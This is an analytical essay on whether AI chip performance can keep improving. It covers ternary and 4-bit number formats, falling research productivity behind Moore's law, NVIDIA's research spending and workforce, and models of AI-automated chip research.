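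The ternary model's average is 1.5 points higher, but its file is 62% larger. At MiniCPM5-2B's storage per parameter, the ternary model's 2.53 gigabytes could hold a 4-bit model with about 3.2 billion parameters, which might well have scored higher. So the comparison doesn't show that ternary weights make better use of memory. The two models also come from different developers, so their training may explain part of the difference.

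*Ternix* also shows that a model can use more bits than its nominal number. The model file takes about 2.2 bits per parameter, not 1.58, and the GPU version multiplies the ternary weights by 8-bit inputs. Shorter weights save memory, but they don't reduce the precision of all the arithmetic by the same amount.

Researchers are also looking for better ways to use 1 or 2 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses k-means, which groups similar values, to choose the values that the codes represent, so they fit the weights instead of following fixed steps. Its scaling law still treats fewer bits as fewer effective parameters, and its bit count includes the scale factors.

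### What chip designers expect

In 2023, Merritt reported that Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, expected further gains from simpler numbers, sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication. In his 2026 lecture in Singapore, according to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits" and that he couldn't discuss some plans for upcoming GPUs. He expected the next step to be harder than going from FP32 to FP16 but saw room for "a bunch of doublings". Going from 4 bits to 1 can supply only about two of those doublings, so any others would have to come from something other than shorter numbers.

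One of his ideas for making each bit more useful is to choose scales that clip a few outliers, which leaves more codes for the common values near zero. He said this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6, but NVFP4 already uses it, so chips that support NVFP4 already have part of that gain.

Another idea is a logarithmic format, which stores only a sign and a fractional power of two. To multiply 2^(3/4) by 2^(6/4), a chip adds 3 and 6 to get 2^(9/4). Dally put the worst-case rounding error in his example at 9%, compared with 13% for floating point. Addition is harder, because the chip has to convert the numbers back to ordinary ones first. It can reduce this work by grouping products whose exponents have the same fractional part, adding up each group and converting only the totals. Dally acknowledged that floating point is almost as good and far more familiar, which is why logarithmic formats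 haven't caught on.

### Whether progress stops with the bits

Numbers can't keep getting shorter forever, because a number with two possible values needs at least one bit if the chip stores it separately. Dally pointed out that arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes, can bring the average below 1 bit. For example, if 90% of weights had one value and 10% another, the theoretical minimum would be 0.47 bits per weight. In the middle layers of *TernaryLM*, about 60% of the weights are zero, so ideal coding would need about 1.37 bits per weight instead of 1.58. But weights that carry any information still need some space, and the chip has to decode them before it can use them, so coding does little for arithmetic.

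Whether useful formats stop near 4 bits is an open question. The energy budget and the scaling laws both suggest that going lower will bring much smaller gains in training. Inference is more promising, because shorter weights reduce memory traffic even if the arithmetic uses longer numbers. A convincing test would compare a large model with 2-bit or ternary weights to a 4-bit model with the same memory use and training budget.

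Even if 4 bits proved to be the limit, chips could still improve in other ways. Dettmers is right that each move to a shorter format can happen only once, but it doesn't follow that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. Rubin's dense 16-bit peak is 1.6 times that of Blackwell Ultra, a gain made without using shorter numbers. Existing chips also have unused capacity, as Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI pointed out in reply to Dettmers in FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling*. NVIDIA, for example, got a 93% gain on GPT-OSS-20B from better software.

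## The research effort behind Moore's law

If shorter number formats stop adding much speed, AI chips will depend more on packing extra transistors onto each chip, an older source of progress. Transistor counts grew at a nearly steady rate for decades, but only because companies kept increasing their research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

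They measure research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. They put the growth rate at 35% a year, which is the same pace as the 41% given earlier for Moore's law, but compounded continuously instead of once a year. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. It fell by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years.

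Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. If that had been true of chips, 18 times the effort would have made density grow 18 times as fast, doubling about every 40 days by 2014.

### How economists count effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing semiconductor companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If companies spend $1 billion and the average income is $100,000, the result is 10,000 "effective researchers", even if the companies employ only 4,000 researchers and spend the rest on equipment. Dividing by wages also adjusts roughly for talent, because less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to the total.

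The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* uses data on 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, whose research also covers many other fields, the paper uses patents to estimate the share of R&D that went to semiconductors. For specialists such as Intel, its main estimate counts all R&D.

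The output measure is the number of transistors on a processor. Bloom and colleagues call this density, but making a chip larger also raises the number.

### Why earlier drafts gave 25-fold and 78-fold

The estimate changed twice before publication. The first draft put the rise in effort at 25-fold, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016). A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues raised it to 78-fold, and the September 2017 working paper lowered it to 18-fold. The research summary from Stanford's SIEPR, *Big ideas are getting harder to find*, still gives the 78-fold figure.

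The first change probably came from adding equipment makers. According to the January draft, leaving them out would reduce the rise from 78-fold to 25-fold, the December figure.

The second change came mainly from adding older conglomerates, including IBM, AT&T and Toshiba, which did much of the early research. Their absence from the January draft made the estimate for 1971 far too low, which exaggerated the growth since then. Intel's share of all semiconductor R&D in 1971 was 2.7% in the January draft but 0.4% in the September version. If the figure for Intel itself didn't change, the estimated total for 1971 rose nearly sevenfold. The total for 2014 would then have risen only about 1.6-fold, since the ratio between the two years fell from 78 to 18.

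The size of this correction shows how much the result depends on the early data. If the data still omit some early research, the true rise is smaller than 18-fold. The data cover only companies, so they would also overstate the rise if universities and governments did a larger share of chip research in 1971 than in 2014.

### A model of research that gets harder

Bloom and colleagues describe falling research productivity with a simple model:

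growth rate of A = a × S × A^(−b)

Here A is density, S is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly research gets harder as density rises. If b were zero, constant effort would produce constant growth.

For the growth rate to stay constant, S × A^(−b) must stay constant. Each time density doubles, A^(−b) shrinks by a factor of 2^b, so effort has to grow by the same factor. This means the growth rate of effort must be b times that of density. Since effort grew by about 7% a year and density by 35%, b is about 7/35, or 0.2.

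With this value, each doubling of density requires 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as much effort as the last. Over 43 years of Moore's law, density doubled 21.5 times, so the required effort grew by a factor of 1.15^21.5, or about 20. The measured factor is 18, and the difference comes from rounding b.

The working paper's estimate of b is lower for chips than for any other case except one measure of cotton research. For the US economy as a whole, b is 3.4, so after overall productivity doubles, maintaining the same growth rate would take about ten times as much research. Each doubling of chip density made the next only a little harder, but density doubled so many times that research productivity fell quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for more research because demand for better chips was growing so fast.

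### Progress with constant effort

The model also predicts what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Suppose density starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate g. With constant effort, the growth rate becomes g × A^(−b). The quantity A^b grows b times as fast as A in percentage terms, so it increases by A^b × b × g × A^(−b) = b × g each year. That is a fixed amount, so after t years

A^b = 1 + b × g × t, and A = (1 + b × g × t)^(1/b)

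With b = 0.2 and g = 0.35, density after t years is (1 + 0.07t)^5 times its starting level. After ten years it is 1.7^5, or about 14 times that level. If effort had kept growing, density would have been about 33 times the starting level.

| Years | Density with growing effort | Effort this requires | Density with constant effort | Growth rate with constant effort | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
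| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35% | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 33 | 2 | 14 | 21% | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 1,100 | 4 | 80 | 15% | 4.8 years |
| 40 | 1.2 million | 16 | 790 | 9% | 7.5 years |

With constant research effort, density would double 3.8 times in the first decade instead of five. The growth rate would keep falling towards zero, but density would never stop rising.

Between these two cases, effort could keep growing, but more slowly than before. The growth rate of density would then settle at the growth rate of effort divided by b. If effort grew by 3.5% a year, half its historical rate, density would eventually grow by 17.5% a year, doubling every four years. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't by itself imply stagnation. The essay *Draft for comment* makes the same point about the economy as a whole.

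### Sensitivity to the choice of R&D

The working paper repeats the estimate with several measures of R&D. The last two columns of the table show the model's results for each measure. The patent-weighted measures count only a fraction of each company's R&D, equal to the fraction of its patents that are for semiconductors.

| R&D counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | b | Ten-year growth in density with constant effort |
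|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 14-fold |
| Patent-weighted | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 17-fold |
| Patent-weighted, conglomerates and newer specialists count less | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 16-fold |
| Main estimate, conglomerates and newer specialists count less | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 14-fold |
| Intel only, patent-weighted | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 9-fold |

The Intel figure mostly reflects how small the company was in 1971, so it is a poor guide to the industry. Among the other measures, the rise in effort varies by a factor of three, but the ten-year forecast only ranges from 14-fold to 17-fold because b depends on the logarithm of the rise.

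Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number may less than double the rate of new ideas. The working paper tests this by replacing S with S^0.75, which reduces the yearly fall in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. If effort stayed constant, density would then grow about 17-fold in ten years. But steady growth would still require effort to rise by about 7% a year, because each additional researcher would contribute less.

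### What counts as an idea

The 18-fold fall depends on measuring progress in percentages, a choice the economist Brad DeLong objected to in *Must-Read* (2017). By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its original level. He asked why anyone should be surprised that adding another 32 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did.

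Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make the same point with the published data in a 2021 critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They calculate that the number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the transistor count.

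Both results can be true of the same data. In the model, a unit of effort adds a number of transistors proportional to A × A^(−0.2) = A^0.8, which rises with density, but a percentage proportional to A^(−0.2), which falls. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim is about exponential growth. They had already acknowledged in the paper that a title asking whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve would have been more accurate.

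*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives a reason to expect constant effort to produce exponential growth. If each chef invents one recipe a year and the number of chefs stays the same, the percentage growth in recipes falls as the total rises, even though inventing a recipe gets no harder. But researchers also get better tools as the economy grows, such as faster computers, so the same number of people should produce more each year. In some growth models, this improvement is just enough to keep percentage growth constant, a prediction that the chip data contradict.

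The definition of an idea matters little for predicting chip progress. Moore's law describes percentage growth, and sustaining that growth took much more research effort over time.

A different measure of chip progress would change b, but not necessarily the 18-fold fall in research productivity. If some measure of speed had doubled every year throughout the period, its growth rate would have been twice as high in both 1971 and 2014, so research productivity would still have fallen 18-fold, but b would be about 0.1 instead of 0.2. The size of the fall would differ only if the measure's growth rate had changed over time. One-off gains, such as those from tensor cores and shorter formats, can make research look more productive for a while if the measure includes them.

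Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant 35% growth rate instead of measuring it year by year, so the whole 18-fold fall comes from the R&D data. They argue that any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall larger.

### Research with other goals

Companies also do research that isn't meant to raise the number of transistors on a chip. Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Work on circuit design, such as NVIDIA's later work on tensor cores, can make a chip much faster without adding transistors, but the main estimate would count it as effort behind Moore's law.

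The patent-weighted measure removes much of this research and still shows an eightfold rise. What's New Under the Sun argues that other goals can't explain the whole increase. Research productivity would have stayed constant only if the share of semiconductor R&D aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip had fallen from 100% to about 5%. With the patent-weighted estimate, that share would still have had to fall to an eighth of its 1971 level.

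Guzey and colleagues show that several adjustments together could remove the increase entirely:

1. Counting only semiconductor research, as the patent-weighted measure does, cuts the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold.
2. Semiconductor patents also cover products such as solar cells and sensors. If the number of uses that companies worked on doubled, only half of the remaining research is relevant, and the rise falls to 4-fold.
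3. If the typical researcher's ability fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile as talented people moved into software, each might produce a quarter as many ideas. Adjusted for talent, effort would not have risen at all.
4. If companies became older and more bureaucratic, and this made producing ideas twice as hard, ideas themselves would have become twice as easy to find.

Only the first of these adjustments comes from data on chip companies, and the second is a supposition. The third draws on studies of mathematically gifted American students, in which those in the top 0.25% were roughly 6 to 18 times as likely to earn a patent, publish research or complete a science doctorate as those between the top 0.75% and the top 1%. Applying that gap to chip engineers is a large extrapolation. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and find it implausible that the required number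 of researchers stayed constant.

The data may already include part of their third adjustment, because dividing R&D spending by wages gives less weight to lower-paid researchers. Guzey and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that pay reflects talent accurately. They suspect that pay understates the differences in talent between researchers, in which case the estimate gives weaker researchers too much weight.

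The third and fourth adjustments mostly explain why research productivity fell, rather than show that it didn't. If chip companies lost talent and became bureaucratic, keeping Moore's law going still took more spending. The first two adjustments alone leave a fourfold rise, which implies a b of about 0.09. With constant effort, progress would then still slow, but much less than in the main estimate. Density would rise 21-fold in ten years instead of 14-fold, compared with 33-fold if effort kept growing.

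If research gets harder because density is higher, as the model assumes, no reform could fully reverse the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes, such as companies doing more research to defend their market position or governments funding less basic science. If these explain much of the fall, better institutions could recover some of the lost productivity.

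### Evidence beyond the original study

Later research has tested the broader claim more than the chip result. What's New Under the Sun describes a 2020 study by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method to companies in Germany and China, using sales growth to measure output. The study found that research productivity fell about as fast in Germany as in the United States, and much faster in China. A 2020 master's thesis by Besiroglu found a similar pattern in machine learning. In computer vision, the number of researchers had grown about tenfold, but progress had not visibly sped up.

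The results are mixed. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) studied the years from 1996 to 2015 and found that research productivity in manufacturing fell in all five countries they examined. Among individual Japanese industries, it rose in some and fell in others, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. In German information services, research productivity was higher in the second decade than in the first. None of these studies measures research on chips, and sales or economic productivity can change for many reasons besides research. The studies make a general decline more plausible, but they can't confirm the value of b for Moore's law.

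The chip data in the original study end in 2014, before tensor cores. The transistor counts given earlier for NVIDIA's chips provide a rough check on later growth. From the P100 in 2016 to Rubin in 2026, the number of transistors rose 22-fold per GPU but only 11-fold per die, because Rubin has two dies. The model predicts 14-fold growth over ten years even if research effort stays constant. Two chips from one company are weak evidence. But unless chip research shrank during that decade, the count per die suggests either that growth had already slowed by 2016 or that research has been getting harder faster than a b of 0.2 implies.

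## Whether AI chip progress needs a growing research workforce

The limit on shorter number formats and the falling research productivity behind Moore's law can be combined into one argument about the future of AI chips:

1. Shorter formats give a one-off gain, because a number can't have fewer bits forever.
2. Once chipmakers have used up that gain, further speed has to come from transistors, packaging, memory, sparsity and better design.
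3. Each further percentage improvement from these sources takes more research than the last.
4. Steady exponential progress therefore needs research effort that keeps growing.
5. The number of human researchers can't grow without limit.

If all five steps hold, progress will slow once research effort stops growing. People sometimes confuse this with the much stronger claim that progress will stop. In Bloom and colleagues' model, constant effort still raises transistor density 14-fold in ten years, compared with 33-fold if effort keeps growing. The stronger claim needs a further premise, such as that chips are about to reach a physical limit or that companies have a reason to stop paying for research.

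### Gains without shorter numbers

Most of the large gains in AI chips since 2016 could happen only once. NVIDIA introduced tensor cores in 2017, structured sparsity in 2020, FP8 in 2022, and both 4-bit floating point and a second die in 2024. Few shorter formats remain, but engineers may keep finding other one-time gains. Moore's law itself came from a long series of one-time manufacturing changes.

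The newest chips show how much speed NVIDIA can add without using fewer bits per number. The table compares the H100 from 2022 with Rubin, which NVIDIA reported shipping in November 2026. The last two columns use the two figures for Rubin's power given earlier.

| Dense peak | H100 | Rubin | Gain | Gain per die | Gain per watt at 1,800 W | Gain per watt at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (teraFLOP/s) | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
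| FP8 (teraFLOP/s) | 2,000 | 17,500 | 8.8 times | 4.4 times | 3.4 times | 2.7 times |

The fourfold gain in FP16 exactly matches what Moore's law would give over four years. But the second die accounts for half of it, and power rose by at least a factor of 2.6. A data centre with a fixed power supply would get only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much FP16 computing from the newer chip. FP8 improved more only because Rubin's designers favoured it over FP16, which looks like another one-off gain.

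Extra packaging and power also raise costs. A second die roughly doubles the silicon in each GPU, and adding more dies has proved difficult, as with the cancelled four-die Rubin. If power per GPU kept growing 2.6-fold every four years, it would reach nearly 12 kilowatts by 2034.

Memory and connections between GPUs have improved faster. Memory bandwidth grew 2.4-fold from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, doubling every 2.4 years, compared with every four years in Epoch AI's older data. Linking more GPUs together has also raised each one's capacity for agent work. In the *Business* section of its 2026 annual filing, NVIDIA claims that Rubin can cut the cost per token to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's. This is the seller's best case, and the gain in training is much smaller.

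So chipmakers haven't run out of ways to make chips faster. But recent gains within the same number format took much more silicon and power, whereas shorter formats reduced the silicon and energy needed for each multiplication.

### NVIDIA's research effort

Bloom and colleagues studied transistor counts, not the speed of AI chips, and their data end in 2014. NVIDIA's annual filings allow a rough test of whether AI chip speed follows the same pattern. Its *Form 10-K* (2016) covers the year to January 2016, shortly before the P100 appeared, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to January 2026.

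| | Year to January 2016 | Year to January 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 9,227 | 42,000 | 4.6 times |
| R&D employees | 6,566 | 31,000 | 4.7 times |
| R&D spending | $1.33 billion | $18.5 billion | 13.9 times |
| Spending per R&D employee | $203,000 | $597,000 | 2.9 times |

Nearly all this growth came after the P100's development, because R&D spending had stayed between $1.33 billion and $1.36 billion for three years. Growth has since accelerated, and NVIDIA (2026) reports spending $13.4 billion in the six months to July 2026, up 62% from a year earlier. The two years to January 2026 account for 41% of the $76.7 billion that NVIDIA has spent on R&D since its founding in 1993.

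If research productivity had stayed constant, 4.7 times as many researchers should have made performance grow about 4.7 times as fast. Growth in TPP, which adjusts for the length of numbers, instead slowed, from doubling about every 12 months between the P100 and the A100 to about every 15 months between the A100 and Rubin. If the comparison starts with the V100, which leaves out the jump from the first tensor cores, the doubling time fell from 27 months before the A100 to 15 months after it, but the growth rate still less than doubled.

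Another way to measure research productivity is to count how many times performance doubled for each doubling of research effort. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate for transistor density is about five, because density grew by 35% a year and effort by 7%. The table gives the same ratio for NVIDIA, using the earlier P100-to-Rubin comparison. The last row compares the P100 with the GB300 from 2025, because Epoch AI's price data end there.

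| Measure of progress | Gain | Doublings | Doublings per doubling of R&D staff | Doublings per doubling of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per GPU | 22 times | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| FP16, dense | 189 times | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Highest TPP | 413 times | 8.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Highest TPP per watt | 69 times | 6.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Highest TPP per dollar | 37 times | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

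If we divided spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, the ratios would fall between those in the last two columns. All of these ratios are below five, so by this measure NVIDIA's research became harder faster than the industry's did before 2014.

That comparison probably overstates how much NVIDIA's research on faster GPUs grew. More than half of NVIDIA's engineers work on software, and since 2016 the company has expanded into networking, general-purpose processors and AI models. Its R&D spending also includes pay in shares, whose price rose 14-fold in the five years to January 2026. The filings leave out research by the companies that make NVIDIA's chips and memory. If their research grew more slowly than NVIDIA's, the combined effort behind each chip rose less than the table implies.

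Like Intel in its early decades, NVIDIA has grown too fast to be a good guide to the whole industry. On the other hand, NVIDIA's gains in TPP include tensor cores and other one-off improvements, which make the return on its research look higher than future returns may be. The filings therefore support the claim that AI speed takes growing research effort, but they can't establish how quickly that effort has to grow.

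### The supply of researchers

Money isn't yet the main limit on NVIDIA's research. Its R&D spending fell as a share of revenue, from 9.9% in the year to January 2025 to 8.6% the next year and 7.3% in the quarter to July 2026. Finding enough skilled people may be harder than paying for them.

Published workforce figures mostly combine researchers with factory staff, so it is hard to tell from them how many researchers there are. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* describes chip factory staff as a mix of engineers and scientists, technicians, and production-line workers. Many engineers keep existing production running instead of developing new technology. The SEMI Foundation, the charitable arm of a chip industry association, projects that the industry will need about 2.6 million workers worldwide by 2030 across all roles. NVIDIA's 31,000 R&D employees would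 be 1.2% of that total.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023) projected that the US semiconductor workforce would grow from 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030, or about 4% a year. Research effort had to grow by 7% a year to sustain Moore's law, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because most of these workers aren't researchers. The association considered 67,000 of the new jobs at risk of going unfilled, including about 17,000 for engineers with a master's degree or doctorate, the group closest to research.

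A 2026 analysis by McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation and a national training network forecasts a larger need. According to Quinn, in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, the US industry will need 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030:

| Role | Additional workers needed |
|---|---|
| Engineers | 104,000 |
| Technicians | 73,000 |
| Computer scientists | 12,000 |

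Manufacturing accounts for 74% of the workers needed, which leaves about 49,000 for design, research and everything else. The expected supply is 62,000 people, and SEMI puts the shortfall at 127,000 to 157,000. Engineers are the hardest to find, with 73% of employers reporting significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48% for technician jobs. New factories may therefore compete with research teams for some of the same people.

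Industry groups have an interest in warning of shortages, because they want governments to pay for training. Their forecasts also depend on companies building all the factories they have announced.

In the longer run, the industry has plenty of room to recruit, since only about 3% of US engineering graduates enter it. If the number of graduates stayed the same and the industry's intake grew by 7% a year, it would hire 6% of them after ten years, 24% after 30 and nearly all of them after 50. This crude calculation suggests that the industry is decades away from running out of potential researchers, though how quickly companies can train and hire specialists matters much sooner.

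Companies can also give their researchers better tools. In the year to January 2026, NVIDIA increased its R&D spending on pay and benefits by 29% and on computing and infrastructure by 79%.

### AI as research labour

If AI systems could replace human researchers, the limited number of human researchers would matter much less. Progress would still need growing research effort, but faster chips could provide it by running more AI researchers.

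In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman starts from Bloom and colleagues' data, in which output rose about a millionfold and research effort 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of output and four of effort, so each doubling of effort came with four to five doublings of output. He argues that if AI researchers ran on the improved chips, a million times as much computing could run a million times as many of them, far more than the 18-fold increase the industry needed.

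Shulman describes the millionfold gain as a gain in computing speed per dollar, but Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip. FP32 speed per dollar has grown somewhat more slowly than Moore's law.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls this process the chip technology feedback loop. In its scenario, AI does all the thinking in research at companies such as NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. This research produces better chips, which run more and better AI, which does more research.

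Whether the loop speeds up depends on a quantity called r, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research (all the work done so far) doubles. The next table assumes that spending on chips stays constant and that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing per dollar. For simplicity, the number of researchers changes only after each doubling of cumulative research.

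| r | AI researchers after one doubling of cumulative research | Time needed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as many | the same |
| 3 | 8 times as many | a quarter as long |
| 5 | 32 times as many | a sixteenth as long |

Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last. If r is 1, the number of AI researchers also doubles each time, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates.

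In Bloom and colleagues' model, r is 1/b, where b measures how quickly research gets harder. Their b of about 0.2 gives an r of 5. At that value, progress would slow if human effort stayed constant and accelerate if the number of AI researchers grew with the chips.

Davidson and colleagues also start with an r of about 5, for computing speed per dollar, and make several adjustments:

- They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r to about 3.
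- Better chips can also train more capable models, which might double r to about 6.
- Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, which might lower r to about 4.
- Some experts think today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, so r may be lower still.

They conclude that r is probably well above 1 and estimate a roughly 65% chance that this loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. They call their work a rough research note, and their estimate leaves out human obstacles such as regulation.

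NVIDIA's record puts r closer to the threshold. Its GPU performance per dollar doubled 2.3 times for each doubling of R&D staff and 1.4 times for each doubling of R&D spending. Multiplying by 60% gives an r of 1.4 for staff, which is above the threshold, and 0.8 for spending, which is below it. These estimates are probably too low, because NVIDIA's R&D covers much more than GPUs and its prices include a large profit margin. They also leave out the benefit of training more capable models. Still, they show that acceleration isn't certain even if AI can do all the thinking.

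The loop would eventually reach physical limits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that better chip technology could increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for efficiency) about a millionfold. At the pace of Moore's law, that would take about 40 years. If the estimate is even roughly right, physical limits should not stop progress soon, contrary to Dettmers's view that GPUs have little left to gain.

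### Experiments, factories and delays

The simple model gives absurd results if AI researchers are the only input. Suppose density at first grows at 35% a year, b is 0.2 and the number of AI researchers is proportional to density. The growth rate is then 0.35 × A^0.8, where A is density relative to its starting level. Density becomes infinite after 1/(0.8 × 0.35) = 3.6 years. In reality, something else would limit progress long before then.

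Chip research also needs laboratories, manufacturing equipment and test chips. If these inputs stayed fixed, the outcome would depend on how well extra thinking could replace them. Three cases use the same starting growth rate and the same b:

| Role of physical inputs | Growth rate of density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs only AI researchers | 0.35 × A^0.8 | infinite after 3.6 years |
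| AI researchers count for 60% and can partly replace the rest | 0.35 × A^0.4 | infinite after 7.1 years |
| Nothing can replace the fixed physical inputs | 0.35 × A^(−0.2) | 14-fold growth in ten years |

In the last case, extra AI researchers add nothing and density grows as slowly as it would with constant human effort. Shulman acknowledges that other inputs would eventually become a bottleneck. Real chip research probably falls between the last two cases, since simulations can replace some experiments but a new manufacturing process has to work in a factory.

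Physical experiments also make chip research harder to automate. Davidson and colleagues note that AI developers can check software automatically, while hardware experiments take place in the physical world. Much of the knowledge about chip research also passes directly from experienced researchers to trainees, which leaves less written material to train AI on. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect AI to automate software research before chip research.

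Even a finished design takes time to affect AI research. According to Davidson and colleagues, factories can start making a new design within weeks, but need about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. A new manufacturing technology also requires changes to the factories, and building a new factory takes years. NVIDIA reports in its annual report that manufacturing some products has taken more than twelve months, which is consistent with such delays. But better software can run immediately on chips that companies already own, so Shulman expects it to matter more at first.

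These delays limit how quickly the loop can speed up, but they don't necessarily stop it from speeding up. NVIDIA already introduces a new data-centre architecture every year, and AI might also shorten the delays.

### AI in chip design so far

AI already does some chip design, though the published examples are far from full automation. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip.

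The improvement was small, and according to the paper, standard design software also found it independently at a later stage. AlphaEvolve therefore saved some work but didn't produce a faster chip than Google would otherwise have made.

AlphaEvolve achieved more with software for existing chips. It made an important matrix multiplication program used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. According to the paper, this kind of optimisation took days instead of months of engineers' work. Researchers can measure the speed of such a program within minutes, but they have to manufacture a new chip before they can test it.
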